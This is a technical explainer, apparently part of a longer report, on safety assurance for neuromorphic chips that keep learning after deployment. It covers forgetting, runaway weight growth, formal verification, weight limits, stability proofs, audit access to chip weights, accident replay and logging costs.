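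Average accuracy can also hide forgetting. The learner's accuracy rose from 55.4% after one short video of each object to 90.0% after 25 rounds. A household robot could improve by the same amount overall while getting worse at recognising an important object, such as a medicine bottle.

### Runaway strengthening

Local learning rules can also make changes that reinforce themselves. In the earlier STDP example, the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, which strengthened their connection from 0.5 to 0.578. The stronger connection makes the sender more likely to trigger the receiver next time, which strengthens the connection again. If nothing opposes this, the weight climbs to the largest value the chip can store, and the receiver fires at almost any input.

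Designers counter this with homeostatic mechanisms, which pull weights or activity back towards a normal level. One of the oldest is Oja's rule, which adds a decay term that grows with the receiving neuron's activity. In the Loihi 2 system's full learning rule, given earlier, the decay term is $-|r|\,y\,\mathbf{w}$, where $r$ is $+1$ after a correct answer and $-1$ after a wrong one. This term should keep the length of the weight vector close to 1.

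The details of the decay matter a great deal. A direct derivation gives $r$ in this term where the final rule has $|r|$. Hajizada and colleagues worked out what would happen if the squared length of the weights were already too large by a small amount $\delta$. With $r$ in the decay term, each update changes this to approximately

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (1 - 2\alpha r y)\,\delta.$$

The excess shrinks after a correct answer and grows after a wrong one. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a match $y$ of 0.8, each wrong answer multiplies the excess by 1.016, so 100 wrong answers in a row would make it roughly five times as large. With $|r|$, the existing excess shrinks after every answer. However, a wrong answer then also shortens the weights, so the neuron responds more weakly until correct answers restore its strength.

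A regulator who examined only the weights at approval would miss this difference, because two devices could start with the same weights but have different decay terms. Homeostasis limits only the size of the weights. A weight vector of length 1 can still turn to match any pattern, so homeostasis prevents runaway activity but does not keep the device close to its approved behaviour.

### When a robot's actions choose its training data

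Engineers choose what a robot learns from before it is approved, but afterwards the robot's own behaviour partly determines this. An experiment by Intel, the Italian Institute of Technology and the Technical University of Munich shows how this works. A simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, looked at objects through an event camera, and a first-generation Loihi chip learned to recognise them. Only one layer of the network learned, as in the later Loihi 2 system.

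A small group of neurons on the chip tracked, for example, whether an object was present but not recognised. When recognition failed, the robot asked the user for a label and stored the new view. When it gave the wrong name, the chip updated both the memory it had wrongly chosen and the one it should have chosen. Sandamirskaya, who led Intel's team, reports that the robot learned eight objects from eight angles each and recognised them with 96% accuracy. She says the chip used 150 times less energy than a conventional processor, while Intel's announcement gives the saving as "up to 175x".

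The robot in this design gets new lessons where it fails, which is efficient if it detects its failures. If it confidently mistakes a bottle of bleach for juice, it will not ask for a label, and the mistake will last until a person corrects it. Other feedback loops can be harder to spot. A delivery robot that slips once on a ramp may learn to avoid ramps, and then it never gets the experience it needs to climb them safely. Tests that use a fixed set of examples cannot reproduce either loop, because the examples do not depend on what the robot does.

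### Why a test of one machine says little about another

Identical machines begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ. In the STDP example, the same connection ended with a weight of either 0.578 or 0.407, depending on a ten-millisecond difference in when one neuron fired. Two robots with those weights will respond differently to the same scene. They may then act differently and so learn from different scenes.

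No experiment seems to have followed a fleet of learning neuromorphic machines for months, so the evidence on how far they diverge from one another is indirect. Hajizada and colleagues trained their system on the same objects in three different orders. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 2.5 percentage points after one round of videos and only 0.4 after 25 rounds. This is mildly reassuring, since differences in early experience mattered less as the systems saw more. But robots in different homes would also encounter different objects, which the experiment did not test.

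Systems with similar accuracy can also behave differently. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) compared two spiking networks trained from different random starting points to recognise spoken commands. Their accuracies were close, but tiny changes to the timing of the input spikes changed one network's answer 5.21 times as often as the other's. Most of the gap came from four recordings. Both networks had stopped learning, and machines that kept learning separately would have more opportunities to diverge.

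Dikmen also tested a larger frozen network, with 3.3 million trainable parameters, on 100 recordings. He tried all 725,070 possible changes that moved one unit of input into a neighbouring five-millisecond time slot. Average accuracy rose from 84.00% to 84.54% because some changes corrected mistakes. But for 13 of the 84 recordings that the network had originally got right, at least one change led to a wrong answer, and five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. A regulator who saw only the average would have concluded that these timing changes were harmless.

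A test result may not hold when the same weights are run in a different way. In the software that Dikmen used, recordings processed together could influence one another, and changing their order altered 531 answers. He traced the problem to one stage of the network and removed it. Developers can fix such faults if they check for them.

### What the experiments on physical chips measured

*Nengo and low-power AI hardware for robust, embedded neurorobotics* (DeWolf, Jaworski and Eliasmith, 2020) describes the best-documented case of on-chip learning in a physical robot, in which Loihi helped a robot arm cope with an unexpected weight.

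The standard method for moving a joint, which *Closed-Loop Neuromorphic Benchmarks* sets out, is the proportional-derivative controller:

$$u = K_p(q_d - q) + K_d(\dot q_d - \dot q).$$

Here $q$ is the joint's position, $q_d$ is the desired position, dots mark speeds, and $u$ is the signal to the motor. The first term pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second slows the joint as it arrives. Such a controller pushes only when there is an error, so an arm holding a heavy object sags below its target. Industrial controllers usually add a third term that builds up as the error persists. DeWolf and colleagues instead added the output of 1,000 spiking neurons that learned a correction for each region of positions and speeds.

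The six-jointed arm held a two-pound weight and reached from the same starting point to the same target 50 times, learning throughout. The team repeated this five times with different random settings for the neurons. They scaled the error so that the basic controller's was 0% with an empty hand and 100% with the weight. The industrial controller reduced the error to 39.1%, and the network on Loihi reduced it to 26.7%. Running the network on a conventional processor used 4.6 times as much power as running it on Loihi.

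The same network reached only 37.6% on that conventional processor and 36.2% on a graphics processor. DeWolf and colleagues attribute the graphics processor's high initial error to its slower responses, but the conventional processor responded almost as quickly as Loihi. Whatever the cause, the same learning method behaved differently on different hardware, so a manufacturer could not safely rely on tests from one processor when selling the system on another.

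The team did not report what happened when the arm put the weight down. The network would still have supplied the extra lift it had learned, so the first reach with an empty hand might have overshot. Continued learning might have corrected this within a few reaches, but a person standing near the arm would want to know how far it could overshoot before then.

| Experiment | What could change | Length | Were old skills retested? | Safety measure |
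|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object learning on Loihi with a simulated robot (Sandamirskaya) | One layer, for eight objects | No duration given | Recognition tested during the sessions, with no separate figure for forgetting | None reported |
| Arm control on Loihi (DeWolf and colleagues) | Output weights of 1,000 neurons | 50 reaches, repeated five times | No | None reported |
| Object learning on Loihi 2 from recorded video (Hajizada and colleagues) | Up to 300 stored patterns | 40 steps in one test, 25 rounds of 40 videos in another | Yes, after every step | None reported |

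All three experiments measured how well the system did its task. A safety measure would be, for example, the greatest force the arm applied or how often the robot mistook a dangerous object for a harmless one. Even with such measures, results would be difficult to compare, since Marchisio and Shafique found no consistent benchmarks across neuromorphic platforms. The experiments show that these chips can learn something useful within a session, but provide almost no evidence about how a device behaves after a year of learning.

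### How formal verification works

Even a very long test covers only the inputs tried, whereas formal verification aims to cover every input in a stated range. If verification succeeds, it produces a certificate, which is a proof that the network's output stays within stated limits for those inputs and a given set of weights.

Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, did this by turning a spiking network into a set of equations and inequalities. With a threshold of 1, each neuron $i$ at each time step $t$ follows

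$$S_{i,t} = \sum_j w_{ji}A_{j,t}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \lfloor \max(0,\ \lambda P_{i,t-1} + S_{i,t}) \rfloor, \qquad P_{i,t} = \lambda P_{i,t-1} + S_{i,t} - A_{i,t}.$$

$S$ is the input arriving at that step, $P$ the stored potential and $\lambda$ the fraction of the potential that remains from the previous step. $A$ is the size of the spike, which in this type of neuron can be any whole number. The weights $w_{ji}$ are known constants, while the network's inputs, the potentials and the spikes are unknowns.

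The engineers then add the condition that the network's output lies outside its safe range, and give all the conditions to a program called a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy them all, it has found an input that produces an unsafe output. If it proves that no such values exist, the network's output is safe across the whole input range.

Gupta and colleagues checked five small controllers, three for balancing pendulums and two for a car's adaptive cruise control. They proved that two of the pendulum controllers stayed within their safe ranges. The other three failed, and 500 random inputs were enough to show this. The solver was more useful for the double pendulum, whose controller was accurate enough on average to meet its target with three time steps but could still produce an unsafe output. With four steps, the controller was safe.

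These proofs cover a single output of the controller, so they do not establish that the pendulum stays upright over the many outputs that follow. The method also slows down sharply with more time steps, because each one adds a copy of every neuron to the problem. For one controller with 50 hidden neurons, computing the true range of outputs took 0.2 seconds with four time steps and 72 minutes with 17.

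Other researchers use a related kind of solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* applied one called Z3 to ordinary spiking networks. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (2024) did the same for networks that carry information in the timing of their spikes, and *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* did so for networks whose neurons transmit only changes.

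If the neurons behave partly at random, engineers can calculate the probability that a network meets a requirement. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) presents software for this and describes a compromise between a model faithful to biology and one a computer can analyse. Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, hope to verify medium-sized networks but expect to rely on testing for large ones.

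### Interval bounds and larger networks

Interval bounds are faster to calculate because they do not give an exact answer. Engineers start with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculate the lowest and highest potential that each neuron could reach. A neuron with a threshold of 1 cannot fire if its potential must lie between 0.85 and 0.95, and must fire if the range is 1.02 to 1.10. If the range is 0.95 to 1.05, it might do either, and the calculation has to allow for both possibilities in the next layer and at the next time step. The ranges therefore widen as the calculation proceeds, and they may become too wide to prove anything even if the network is safe.

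*Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combined interval bounds with a tighter method that encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines. The method was applied to image classifiers, including one with layers of 512, 256 and 10 neurons, which has about half a million weights when it classifies handwritten digits. This is far larger than anything Gupta and colleagues handled, but the guarantee is weaker. Liang and colleagues could bound the output only after choosing which parts of the input might change, and they could not cover every possible choice, so an attacker could change a different set.

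The main use of the bounds was to train more robust networks. In the best case, deliberate attacks made the original network wrong 50.7% of the time and the retrained one 13.0%, but retraining also raised the error rate on normal images from 0.3% to 4.0%.

A working robot needs a larger network than these solvers can handle. The spiking vision network on the Delft drone had 28,800 neurons, and the fixed image network in front of the Loihi 2 learner has about four million weights. Dikmen could test a network of similar size exhaustively, but only for one kind of small change to 100 recordings. A manufacturer could more realistically verify a small controller at the end of the system and treat the vision network's output as an input that is uncertain within an assumed range. The certificate would then not cover vision errors outside that range.

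### Why learning ends a certificate

The weights are constants in a proof like that of Gupta and colleagues. If one of them changes, the proof still holds for the old network but not for the one now in the device, which may still be safe but has not been proved so.

Verifying the network again after each update is rarely practical. The easiest of the five controllers took 0.07 seconds to verify on a laptop-class processor. The Loihi 2 learner completes an update in 0.33 milliseconds, so it could make about 200 updates in that time, and its network is much larger than the controller's.

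A certificate can survive some learning if it includes a margin. Suppose a device brakes when a weighted sum of 20 inputs exceeds a threshold. Every input lies between 0 and 1, and engineers have proved that in a certain set of dangerous situations the sum exceeds the threshold by at least 0.5. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\Delta w_i$, the sum changes by at most

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{20} \Delta w_i\, x_i\right| \le \sum_{i=1}^{20} |\Delta w_i|.$$

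If each weight can move by 0.01 per update, one update can change the sum by at most $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. After two updates the total change is at most 0.4, which is less than the margin, so the device will still brake. After a third it could be 0.6, so the certificate no longer guarantees that the device will brake. It probably still will, since a change of 0.6 would require all 20 weights to move in the worst direction every time.

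The manufacturer can avoid this by limiting the total change instead of the change per update. If the chip keeps every weight within 0.02 of its approved value, the sum can never change by more than $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$, however many updates there are. The certificate then remains valid as long as the chip enforces the limit and the inputs stay in their range.

This calculation covers one sum at one moment, but a spiking neuron also accumulates past input. If it keeps 80% of its potential from each step to the next, a change of 0.4 at the first step leaves 0.32 at the second. Another 0.4 may arrive then, and the total of 0.72 would exceed the margin. Over many steps without a spike, the total could approach $0.4/(1-0.8) = 2$, so the manufacturer would have to hold each weight within 0.005. In a network with several layers, changes in the early layers also alter the inputs to later ones,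 which uses up more of the margin.

### What weight limits cost

A limit of 0.02 leaves little room for learning. The single STDP event in the earlier example changed a weight by 0.078, almost four times what the limit allows over the device's whole life. A device with this limit could make fine adjustments, such as compensating for a slowly ageing sensor, but probably could not learn a new skill.

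The limit also preserves the device's mistakes. If the approved network wrongly brakes for plastic bags, and does so with a margin of 0.5, learning within the limit cannot correct it. The manufacturer would need to install and verify new weights.

The problem is worse for neurons with many inputs. Each pattern-storing neuron in the Loihi 2 learner has 1,280 inputs, so the same worst-case calculation would limit each weight's change to about 0.0004. The chip stores these weights in 8 bits. If they covered the range from −1 to 1, the smallest possible step would be about 0.008, so no weight could change without exceeding the limit.

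A limit on the combined change would be less restrictive. The Loihi 2 learner scales each input pattern to length 1, and for such inputs the sum cannot change by more than

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\Delta w_i)^2}.$$

If the manufacturer kept this quantity below 0.5, all 1,280 weights could move by 0.013 at once, over 30 times as far as before, and a few weights could move much further. However, the chip would have to track the combined change, which learning circuits that use only local information cannot easily do.

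A system can also leave its old weights alone and store new knowledge in new neurons. Hajizada and colleagues did this on Loihi 2 to simplify the implementation, and estimate that it needs about twice as many neurons as a version that keeps adjusting its memories. The chip had room for 300, so the memory fills up sooner. A certificate would also have to account for the new neurons, since they compete with the old ones to determine the answer.

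### Stability proofs from adaptive control

Control engineers deal with changing weights by proving that the learning rule itself always moves the system in a good direction, rather than proving something about one set of weights. DeWolf and colleagues chose the learning signal for their robot arm on this basis and relied on an earlier published proof for the full controller. A simplified version for a single joint shows the idea.

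Let $e$ be the joint's error and $\mathbf{a}$ the activity of the neurons. Assume that some ideal set of weights $\mathbf{d}^*$ would exactly cancel the unexpected force, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be the weights learned so far. The error then changes according to

$$\dot e = -k e + (\mathbf{d}^* - \mathbf{d})\cdot\mathbf{a}.$$

The ordinary controller reduces the error at a rate $k$, while the part of the force that the network has not yet learned to cancel pushes it up or down. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to its neuron's activity, $\dot{\mathbf{d}} = \kappa\, e\, \mathbf{a}$, where $\kappa$ is the learning rate. Now define a quantity that combines the error with the distance from the ideal weights:

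$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\kappa}\,|\mathbf{d}^* - \mathbf{d}|^2.$$

Working out how $V$ changes over time, the terms that contain the unknown weights cancel, which leaves

$$\dot V = -k e^2.$$

This is never positive, so $V$ cannot grow. The error and the weights therefore stay bounded, and under mild further conditions the error shrinks to zero. Engineers call $V$ a Lyapunov function. The proof holds throughout learning and doesn't require knowing the ideal weights.

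It does depend on several assumptions. The ideal weights must exist, which means the network's inputs must contain enough information to predict the force. In an example from DeWolf and colleagues, the force depends on the joint's angle but the network receives only the joint's speed, so no set of weights could cancel the force. The force must also follow a constant pattern, or at least change slowly compared with the learning. The simplified proof further assumes the sensors are accurate, the motors are strong enough and the corrections arrive without delay. On a real chip, spikes make the signals noisy and weights change in steps, so an engineer has to show that the remaining errors are small enough.

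The proof also allows the error to grow for a while if the weights improve enough to compensate. An arm that will eventually follow its path perfectly might swing wide on the first few reaches. To limit this, the engineer needs an estimate of how large the unexpected force could be.

Most importantly, the proof concerns only whether the arm follows its intended path, which may be unsafe. If a person blocks the arm, the error persists and the learning rule keeps increasing the correction, so the arm pushes harder. A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that takes over near a safety limit, could stop it. The designer can also cap the learned weights to limit the extra force the network can apply. Standard versions of the proof still hold with a cap if the ideal weights lie within it. If the arm picks up something too heavy for the capped weights, it will sag, as it did before it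 learned.

Stability proofs work for the arm because it can measure its own error continuously and the physics of its joints is well understood. An object recogniser has neither advantage. When it mistakes bleach for juice, no sensor measures the size of the error, so there is no equivalent of $e$ to drive towards zero.

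## What can an auditor inspect, copy and replay?

A certificate covers one set of weights, so an auditor who relies on it has to know which weights the device holds now. An investigator has to know which weights the device held at the time of an accident, and needs enough of a record to rerun the network. Some neuromorphic chips make both tasks fairly easy, but on analogue hardware even an exact copy of the weights may behave differently from the original.

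### Three kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify audits by the auditor's access to the system. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole system, including the weights and the activity of individual neurons, and can retrain the network. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

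Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss rare failures and do not let an auditor examine a system's parts separately. Suppose a learning drone completes a hundred test flights without hitting a wall. An auditor watching from outside may not be able to tell whether the network learned to avoid walls or a runtime monitor took over whenever the drone got close to one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves in practice. If the system learns in use, this evidence can go out of date quickly, and the test itself may change the system because it can learn from the test inputs. The auditor therefore has to switch learning off before the test and record which weights the results apply to.

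Kashif and colleagues use the same classification and write that neuromorphic systems "resist all three modes of auditing" because they have millions of constantly changing weights, and tiny differences between weights can alter how the whole network behaves. Their argument does not apply to a frozen network on a digital chip, such as the one on the Delft drone, which an auditor can test and inspect like any other fixed network.

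The claim is partly right for devices that keep learning after sale. Outside-the-box access is affected most, because the developer's files cover the training before sale but not what the owner later taught the device. Only records from the device can fill this gap. Black-box tests still work if the auditor can stop the learning. White-box access depends on whether the weights can be read from the chip.

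### Reading the weights out of each chip

| Hardware | Can an auditor read the weights? | Can an auditor read the neurons' states? | Can an engineer reload the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akida | Yes, through BrainChip's software | Values in the last layer | Yes, including those learned on the device |
| Loihi 2 | Yes, but reading interrupts the chip's work | Intel restricts the hardware documentation | Yes |
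| BrainScaleS-2 | Yes, through processors on the chip | Yes, as approximate digital readings | Yes, but the network may behave differently on another chip |
| Memristor arrays | Approximately, by measuring electrical conductance | Depends on the circuits around the array | Approximately |

Akida is the easiest to audit. BrainChip's programming reference, *Akida runtime API*, lists commands that read a layer's weights, save the whole model to a file and switch learning on or off. Another command copies the learning layer's memory out of the chip or writes a saved copy back. According to BrainChip's *Akida user guide*, a saved model can resume learning after it is reloaded.

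These commands belong to software that runs on a full computer, and a finished product may not offer them. BrainChip's *Akida Engine* describes a smaller library for microcontrollers, whose main functions load a finished model and run it. The product's maker has to write code that can read and write the chip's memory. This code makes it possible to reach the weights, but an outside auditor can use it only if the maker provides access.

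On Loihi 2, small management processors can read and rewrite the weights. Hajizada and colleagues avoided doing this at every learning step because it would interrupt the neuron circuits and slow the system. Copying the weights once a day while a robot charges would be much less of a problem. In an undated forum thread, *Probe weights with Loihi simulator*, a software developer explains that users can fetch the final weights with Intel's tools, or write their own code to fetch them at every step. The developer does not say which generation of Loihi this applies to.

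Getting the tools may be harder for an outside auditor than reading the weights. *A Software Framework for Neuromorphic Computing*, the page for Intel's open-source programming framework Lava, directs anyone who wants to use a Loihi system to join Intel's research community. Only members can open the hardware setup guide.

BrainScaleS-2 has analogue neurons but stores its weights digitally. In *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware*, Spilger, Müller and Schemmel (2024) explain that two processors on the chip can read the weights, the neurons' membrane potentials and the measurements used for learning. These processors cannot directly read the times of individual spikes during an experiment, but equipment outside the chip can record them. Digital readings of a membrane potential are rounded, so the auditor gets an approximate copy of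 the neuron's state.

In a memristor array, each weight is stored as a conductance, which an engineer has to measure by applying a known voltage to the device and reading the current. If 0.2 volts produces 10 microamperes, the conductance is 50 microsiemens. Writing this value into another device is harder because memristors vary, and *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) notes that their switching is also partly random. The engineer would have to send a pulse, measure the result and repeat until the value was close enough, and it might drift afterwards.

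An auditor also has to check where a reading comes from. UC San Diego's *Reading and Writing Synapses* describes a university system whose "read" command returns the copy of the weight stored in the host computer's memory, without reading the hardware. This is fast and works well if the host makes every change. If a chip changed its own weights, the command could return the approved value long after the chip had replaced it.

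As well as inspecting the weights, white-box auditors often calculate gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in each input or weight. A neuron either spikes or does not, so a spiking network has no ordinary gradient at the threshold, and researchers substitute a smooth approximation. An auditor would normally do this calculation on a conventional computer, using a copy of the network. The copy can be exact for a digital chip, as the Delft team showed with the first Loihi, but for an analogue chip the auditor would be analysing an idealised version of the device.

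Coral's *Retrain a classification model on-device with backpropagation* describes small conventional computers that can retrain the last layer of a network and save the result as a new file. An auditor could treat a learning Akida much like one of these computers. Kashif and colleagues' claim is strongest for memristor arrays and other hardware whose learned state is partly analogue.

### Why a copy may fail on another analogue chip

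*Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) traces the differences between analogue neurons on BrainScaleS-2 to small mismatches between transistors. Engineers reduce these differences through calibration, in which they measure each circuit and adjust its settings until it responds as intended. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes calibrating each BrainScaleS-2 chip and storing the results in a data bank. A backup therefore needs the calibration settings as well as the weights, and a replacement chip needs its own settings.

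Calibration is never perfect, and developers sometimes rely on training to compensate for the remaining errors. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that training with the physical hardware in the loop can do this on the first BrainScaleS system. For example, if a neuron's threshold is 1.08 instead of the specified 1, training on that chip can strengthen the connections into the neuron by 8% so that it fires as intended. If an engineer then copies the weights to a chip where that neuron has the correct threshold, it will fire too easily.

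In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) measured how closely a network can adapt to one chip. A prototype BrainScaleS-2 chip with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses learned a simplified version of the video game Pong. The playing field had 32 columns. Each column the ball could occupy had its own input, and the neuron that fired most often set the paddle's target column. The chip received a reward of 1 for aiming at the correct column, 0.3 less for each column it was off, and nothing beyond three columns.

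The learning rule was a form of STDP controlled by reward:

$$\Delta w = \beta\,(R - \bar R)\,A.$$

$A$ measures how often and how closely the sender fired before the receiver, $\beta$ is the learning rate, $R$ is the latest reward and $\bar R$ is the average recent reward for that ball position. A connection that contributed to a result grows stronger if the result was better than usual and weaker if it was worse.

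After 50,000 rounds, which took about 25 seconds, the network aimed well enough to catch the ball from 85% of positions. The team then switched learning off and randomly reassigned the network's outputs to different physical neurons on the same chip, keeping the weights. The success rate fell to an average of 47% over 100 such shuffles. Another 50,000 rounds of learning brought the average back up to 81%.

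This test approximates moving a network to a second chip. It probably overstates the loss for a well-calibrated chip, because the team had not calibrated the neurons individually. The team also tried three physical chips, but moved only general settings such as time constants between them and let each chip learn its own weights. All three learned the game. A manufacturer could therefore replace a broken chip and let the new one learn again, but the customer would receive a network that no auditor had tested.

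Noise is a separate problem because it changes from moment to moment, so calibration cannot remove it. When Wunderlich and colleagues sent the same 20 spikes to the same neuron twice, its potential followed a different path each time, and the number of output spikes could differ. An auditor therefore has to repeat each test and report how often the device produces each output.

### Mortal computation

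Geoffrey Hinton discussed hardware of this kind in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Knowledge on an ordinary computer is in a sense immortal, because if the machine breaks, another can run the same program with the same weights. Hinton proposed giving this up, in what he called mortal computation, to save energy and allow cheaper, less precise manufacturing. Each network would learn to use the peculiarities of its own circuits, so its weights would be useless elsewhere and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

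A network on Loihi 2 is immortal in this sense. The Pong player was partly mortal, since its weights were still partly useful after the shuffle. Self-assembled nanowire networks, which Rager and Webster examined, come closest to Hinton's description because no two have the same wiring.

Hinton suggested that the knowledge could still pass to other hardware through distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the outputs of the first. An auditor could use distillation to make a copy for study, but the copy would be reliable only in situations like those used to train it. If a robot misbehaves in a rare situation missing from that training, the copy may behave correctly. Investigators would therefore need to preserve the original device after an accident, though it may have been damaged in the accident or have changed since.

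### Replaying an accident

Imagine a delivery robot with a learning chip hits a cyclist. To replay the minute before the collision, investigators need the chip's weights at the start of that minute and every input that followed, with its exact time. They also need any rewards or labels the chip received, since these changed its weights.

An accurate replay also needs the neurons' potentials. The example neuron, with a threshold of 1, fired at step 4 because a new spike added 0.5 to the 0.576 remaining from earlier spikes. If the log started at step 4 and left out the potential, the replayed neuron would start at zero, reach only 0.5 and not fire. Learning can also depend on state that the weights don't show. In Akida, for example, a neuron's weights become harder to change as it learns, so two devices with identical weights may learn differently from the same experience.

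Random choices are harder to reproduce. *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024) describes how the first Loihi chip stores learned weights in steps of 2 and uses random rounding. If the learning rule calls for a change of 0.5, the chip adds 2 about a quarter of the time and otherwise adds nothing. After 100 such updates, the weight rises by about 50 on average, but individual runs typically differ from that average by about 9. An exact replay therefore also needs the state of the random number generator.

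Designers can make weight updates predictable. *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) reports an experiment on Loihi that did this by changing weights only in multiples of 2. The team needed predictable updates to keep several copies of the same weights identical, and they would help an investigator do the same. However, restricting updates this way makes learning coarser.

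Auditors can replay some of the randomness on BrainScaleS-2. *Spiking neuromorphic chip learns entangled quantum states* (2020) describes random input spikes from shift registers, digital circuits that always produce the same sequence from the same starting state. A log could store that state in a few bytes. Noise from heat and interference in the analogue circuits has no starting state to store, so auditors can only rerun the event many times and estimate how likely the collision was.

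Investigators could not rely on a noise-free simulation in place of the chip either. In the Pong experiment, noise varied the network's moves, which let it learn which ones earned a reward. A simulation with no added noise never performed better than chance. If investigators used such a simulation to reconstruct how a robot had learned a dangerous habit, the simulated robot might learn nothing.

### What the log would cost

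The Loihi 2 object learner has 384,000 modifiable weights of one byte each, so a complete copy takes 384 kilobytes. If each camera frame becomes 1,280 one-byte numbers and 30 frames arrive every second, a log of the learner's inputs grows by 38 kilobytes a second, or about 3.3 gigabytes a day. The manufacturer could keep only the latest minute of inputs and a copy of the weights from the start of that minute, which would take about 2.7 megabytes. An auditor could then replay the learner, but replaying the frozen image network that feeds it would require the original video.

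A one-minute log may not show the cause of the accident, since the robot could have learned the fatal mistake months earlier. Such a mistake is easier to trace in the Loihi 2 learner because its memories don't change, so the manufacturer can permanently store each one with a date and label. The weights for all 300 memories take up 384 kilobytes, and the dates and labels would add little. An investigator could find the neuron that misclassified the cyclist as a signpost and see when the robot acquired that memory.

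A network that keeps adjusting its weights needs a much larger history. Suppose it has 1,000,000 one-byte weights and changes 500 of them in each update. Recording the position and new value of a changed weight takes about 4 bytes, so each update adds 2 kilobytes to the log. At ten updates a second, the log grows by about 1.7 gigabytes a day. Recording only the changes takes less space than saving a complete copy as long as fewer than a quarter of the weights change in each update.

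BrainScaleS-2 shows how memory limits the record an auditor could replay on real hardware. According to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), each chip has 131,072 synapse circuits. At one byte each, a copy of the weights takes 128 kibibytes, eight times the memory of one of the chip's processors. Spilger and colleagues found no dedicated hardware for recording such data and used 256 mebibytes of memory outside the chip. That would hold at most 2,048 copies, or 34 minutes at one copy a second.

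A delivery robot can easily carry a memory card that holds several days of data. A sensor that must run for over a year on two small batteries has much less room for a log, and every write uses battery power. Detailed logs also weaken one of the main ethical arguments for on-device learning, since they may preserve the recordings of people's homes that local processing was supposed to make unnecessary. Short rolling logs, saved permanently only after a collision or a fault, would reduce both problems.

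### Explaining a spiking network's decision

Replay can show what a network did, but investigators also want to know why. Kashif and colleagues doubt that the usual explanation methods will work for neuromorphic systems. One common method produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that influenced an image network's answer. They argue that doing this for a neuromorphic system would mean correlating spikes from millions of neurons at microsecond precision, and that nobody could understand the result. They suggest studying the network's overall dynamics instead, such as which patterns of activity it settles into and how stable they are.

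For a single neuron, an explanation can be exact. When the example neuron fired at step 4, its potential was the sum of what remained from three earlier spikes:

$$0.5\times 0.8^3 + 0.5\times 0.8^2 + 0.5 = 0.256 + 0.320 + 0.500 = 1.076.$$

The spike at step 4 supplied 46% of the total, the one at step 2 supplied 30%, and the one at step 1 supplied 24%. An auditor can check this explanation by removing one spike at a time. Without the spike at step 1 or step 2, the neuron still fires, but only at step 5. Removing the spike at step 4, which had the largest share, also has the largest effect, because the neuron then does not fire at all.

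Researchers have extended this reasoning to whole networks. *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks Using Inter-Spike Intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) presents heat maps that give more importance to neurons whose spikes come close together. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) combines spike times with weights to estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. Also counting the absence of a spike as evidence improved the explanations.

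Nguyen and colleagues evaluated their method on artificial and real time series. They checked whether the inputs it selected were enough to produce the decision, whether it selected only a few and whether similar inputs received similar explanations. The method did well on all three. These tests are useful because a heat map can look convincing without reflecting how the network reached its answer. The tests do not establish whether an accident investigator could use the explanations to find a fault.

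The methods also need data that the device may not have kept. An explanation based on spike times requires a record of the spikes and applies only to the network's weights at the time of those spikes. If the device learns during use, investigators would first have to restore the earlier network and replay the event.

### What the weight-change ratio can detect

Full logs are expensive, so Kashif and colleagues propose recording a single number, the weight-change ratio:

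$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{number of weights that changed in a given period}}{\text{total number of weights}}.$$

A low and steady ratio would suggest a mostly frozen network, while a sudden rise could indicate new learning or tampering. A regulator could require the device to restrict itself when the ratio exceeds a limit. The ratio takes almost no storage, and publishing it would not reveal the weights.

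To calculate the ratio, they assume that the chip raises a one-bit flag whenever it updates a weight. They write that many neuromorphic chips can do this but name none. Akida's software provides less detail, in a histogram of how far its neurons have progressed in learning. On BrainScaleS-2, the program that updates the weights could count its own changes. Without flags, an auditor can compare two saved copies of the weights, but this misses any weight that changed and then returned to its old value.

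Different hardware can also give different ratios for the same learning task. In the Pong experiment, the chip updated all 1,024 synapses in every round, because noise meant no measurement was certain to be zero. The simulation updated only the 32 that had carried spikes. If every update raised a flag, the chip's ratio would be 1 and the simulation's about 0.03. The ratio also depends on which weights are included in the denominator. One new memory in the Loihi 2 learner changes 1,280 weights, which is 0.33% of the weights that can learn, but 0.03% if the manufacturer also counts the weights in the frozen image network.

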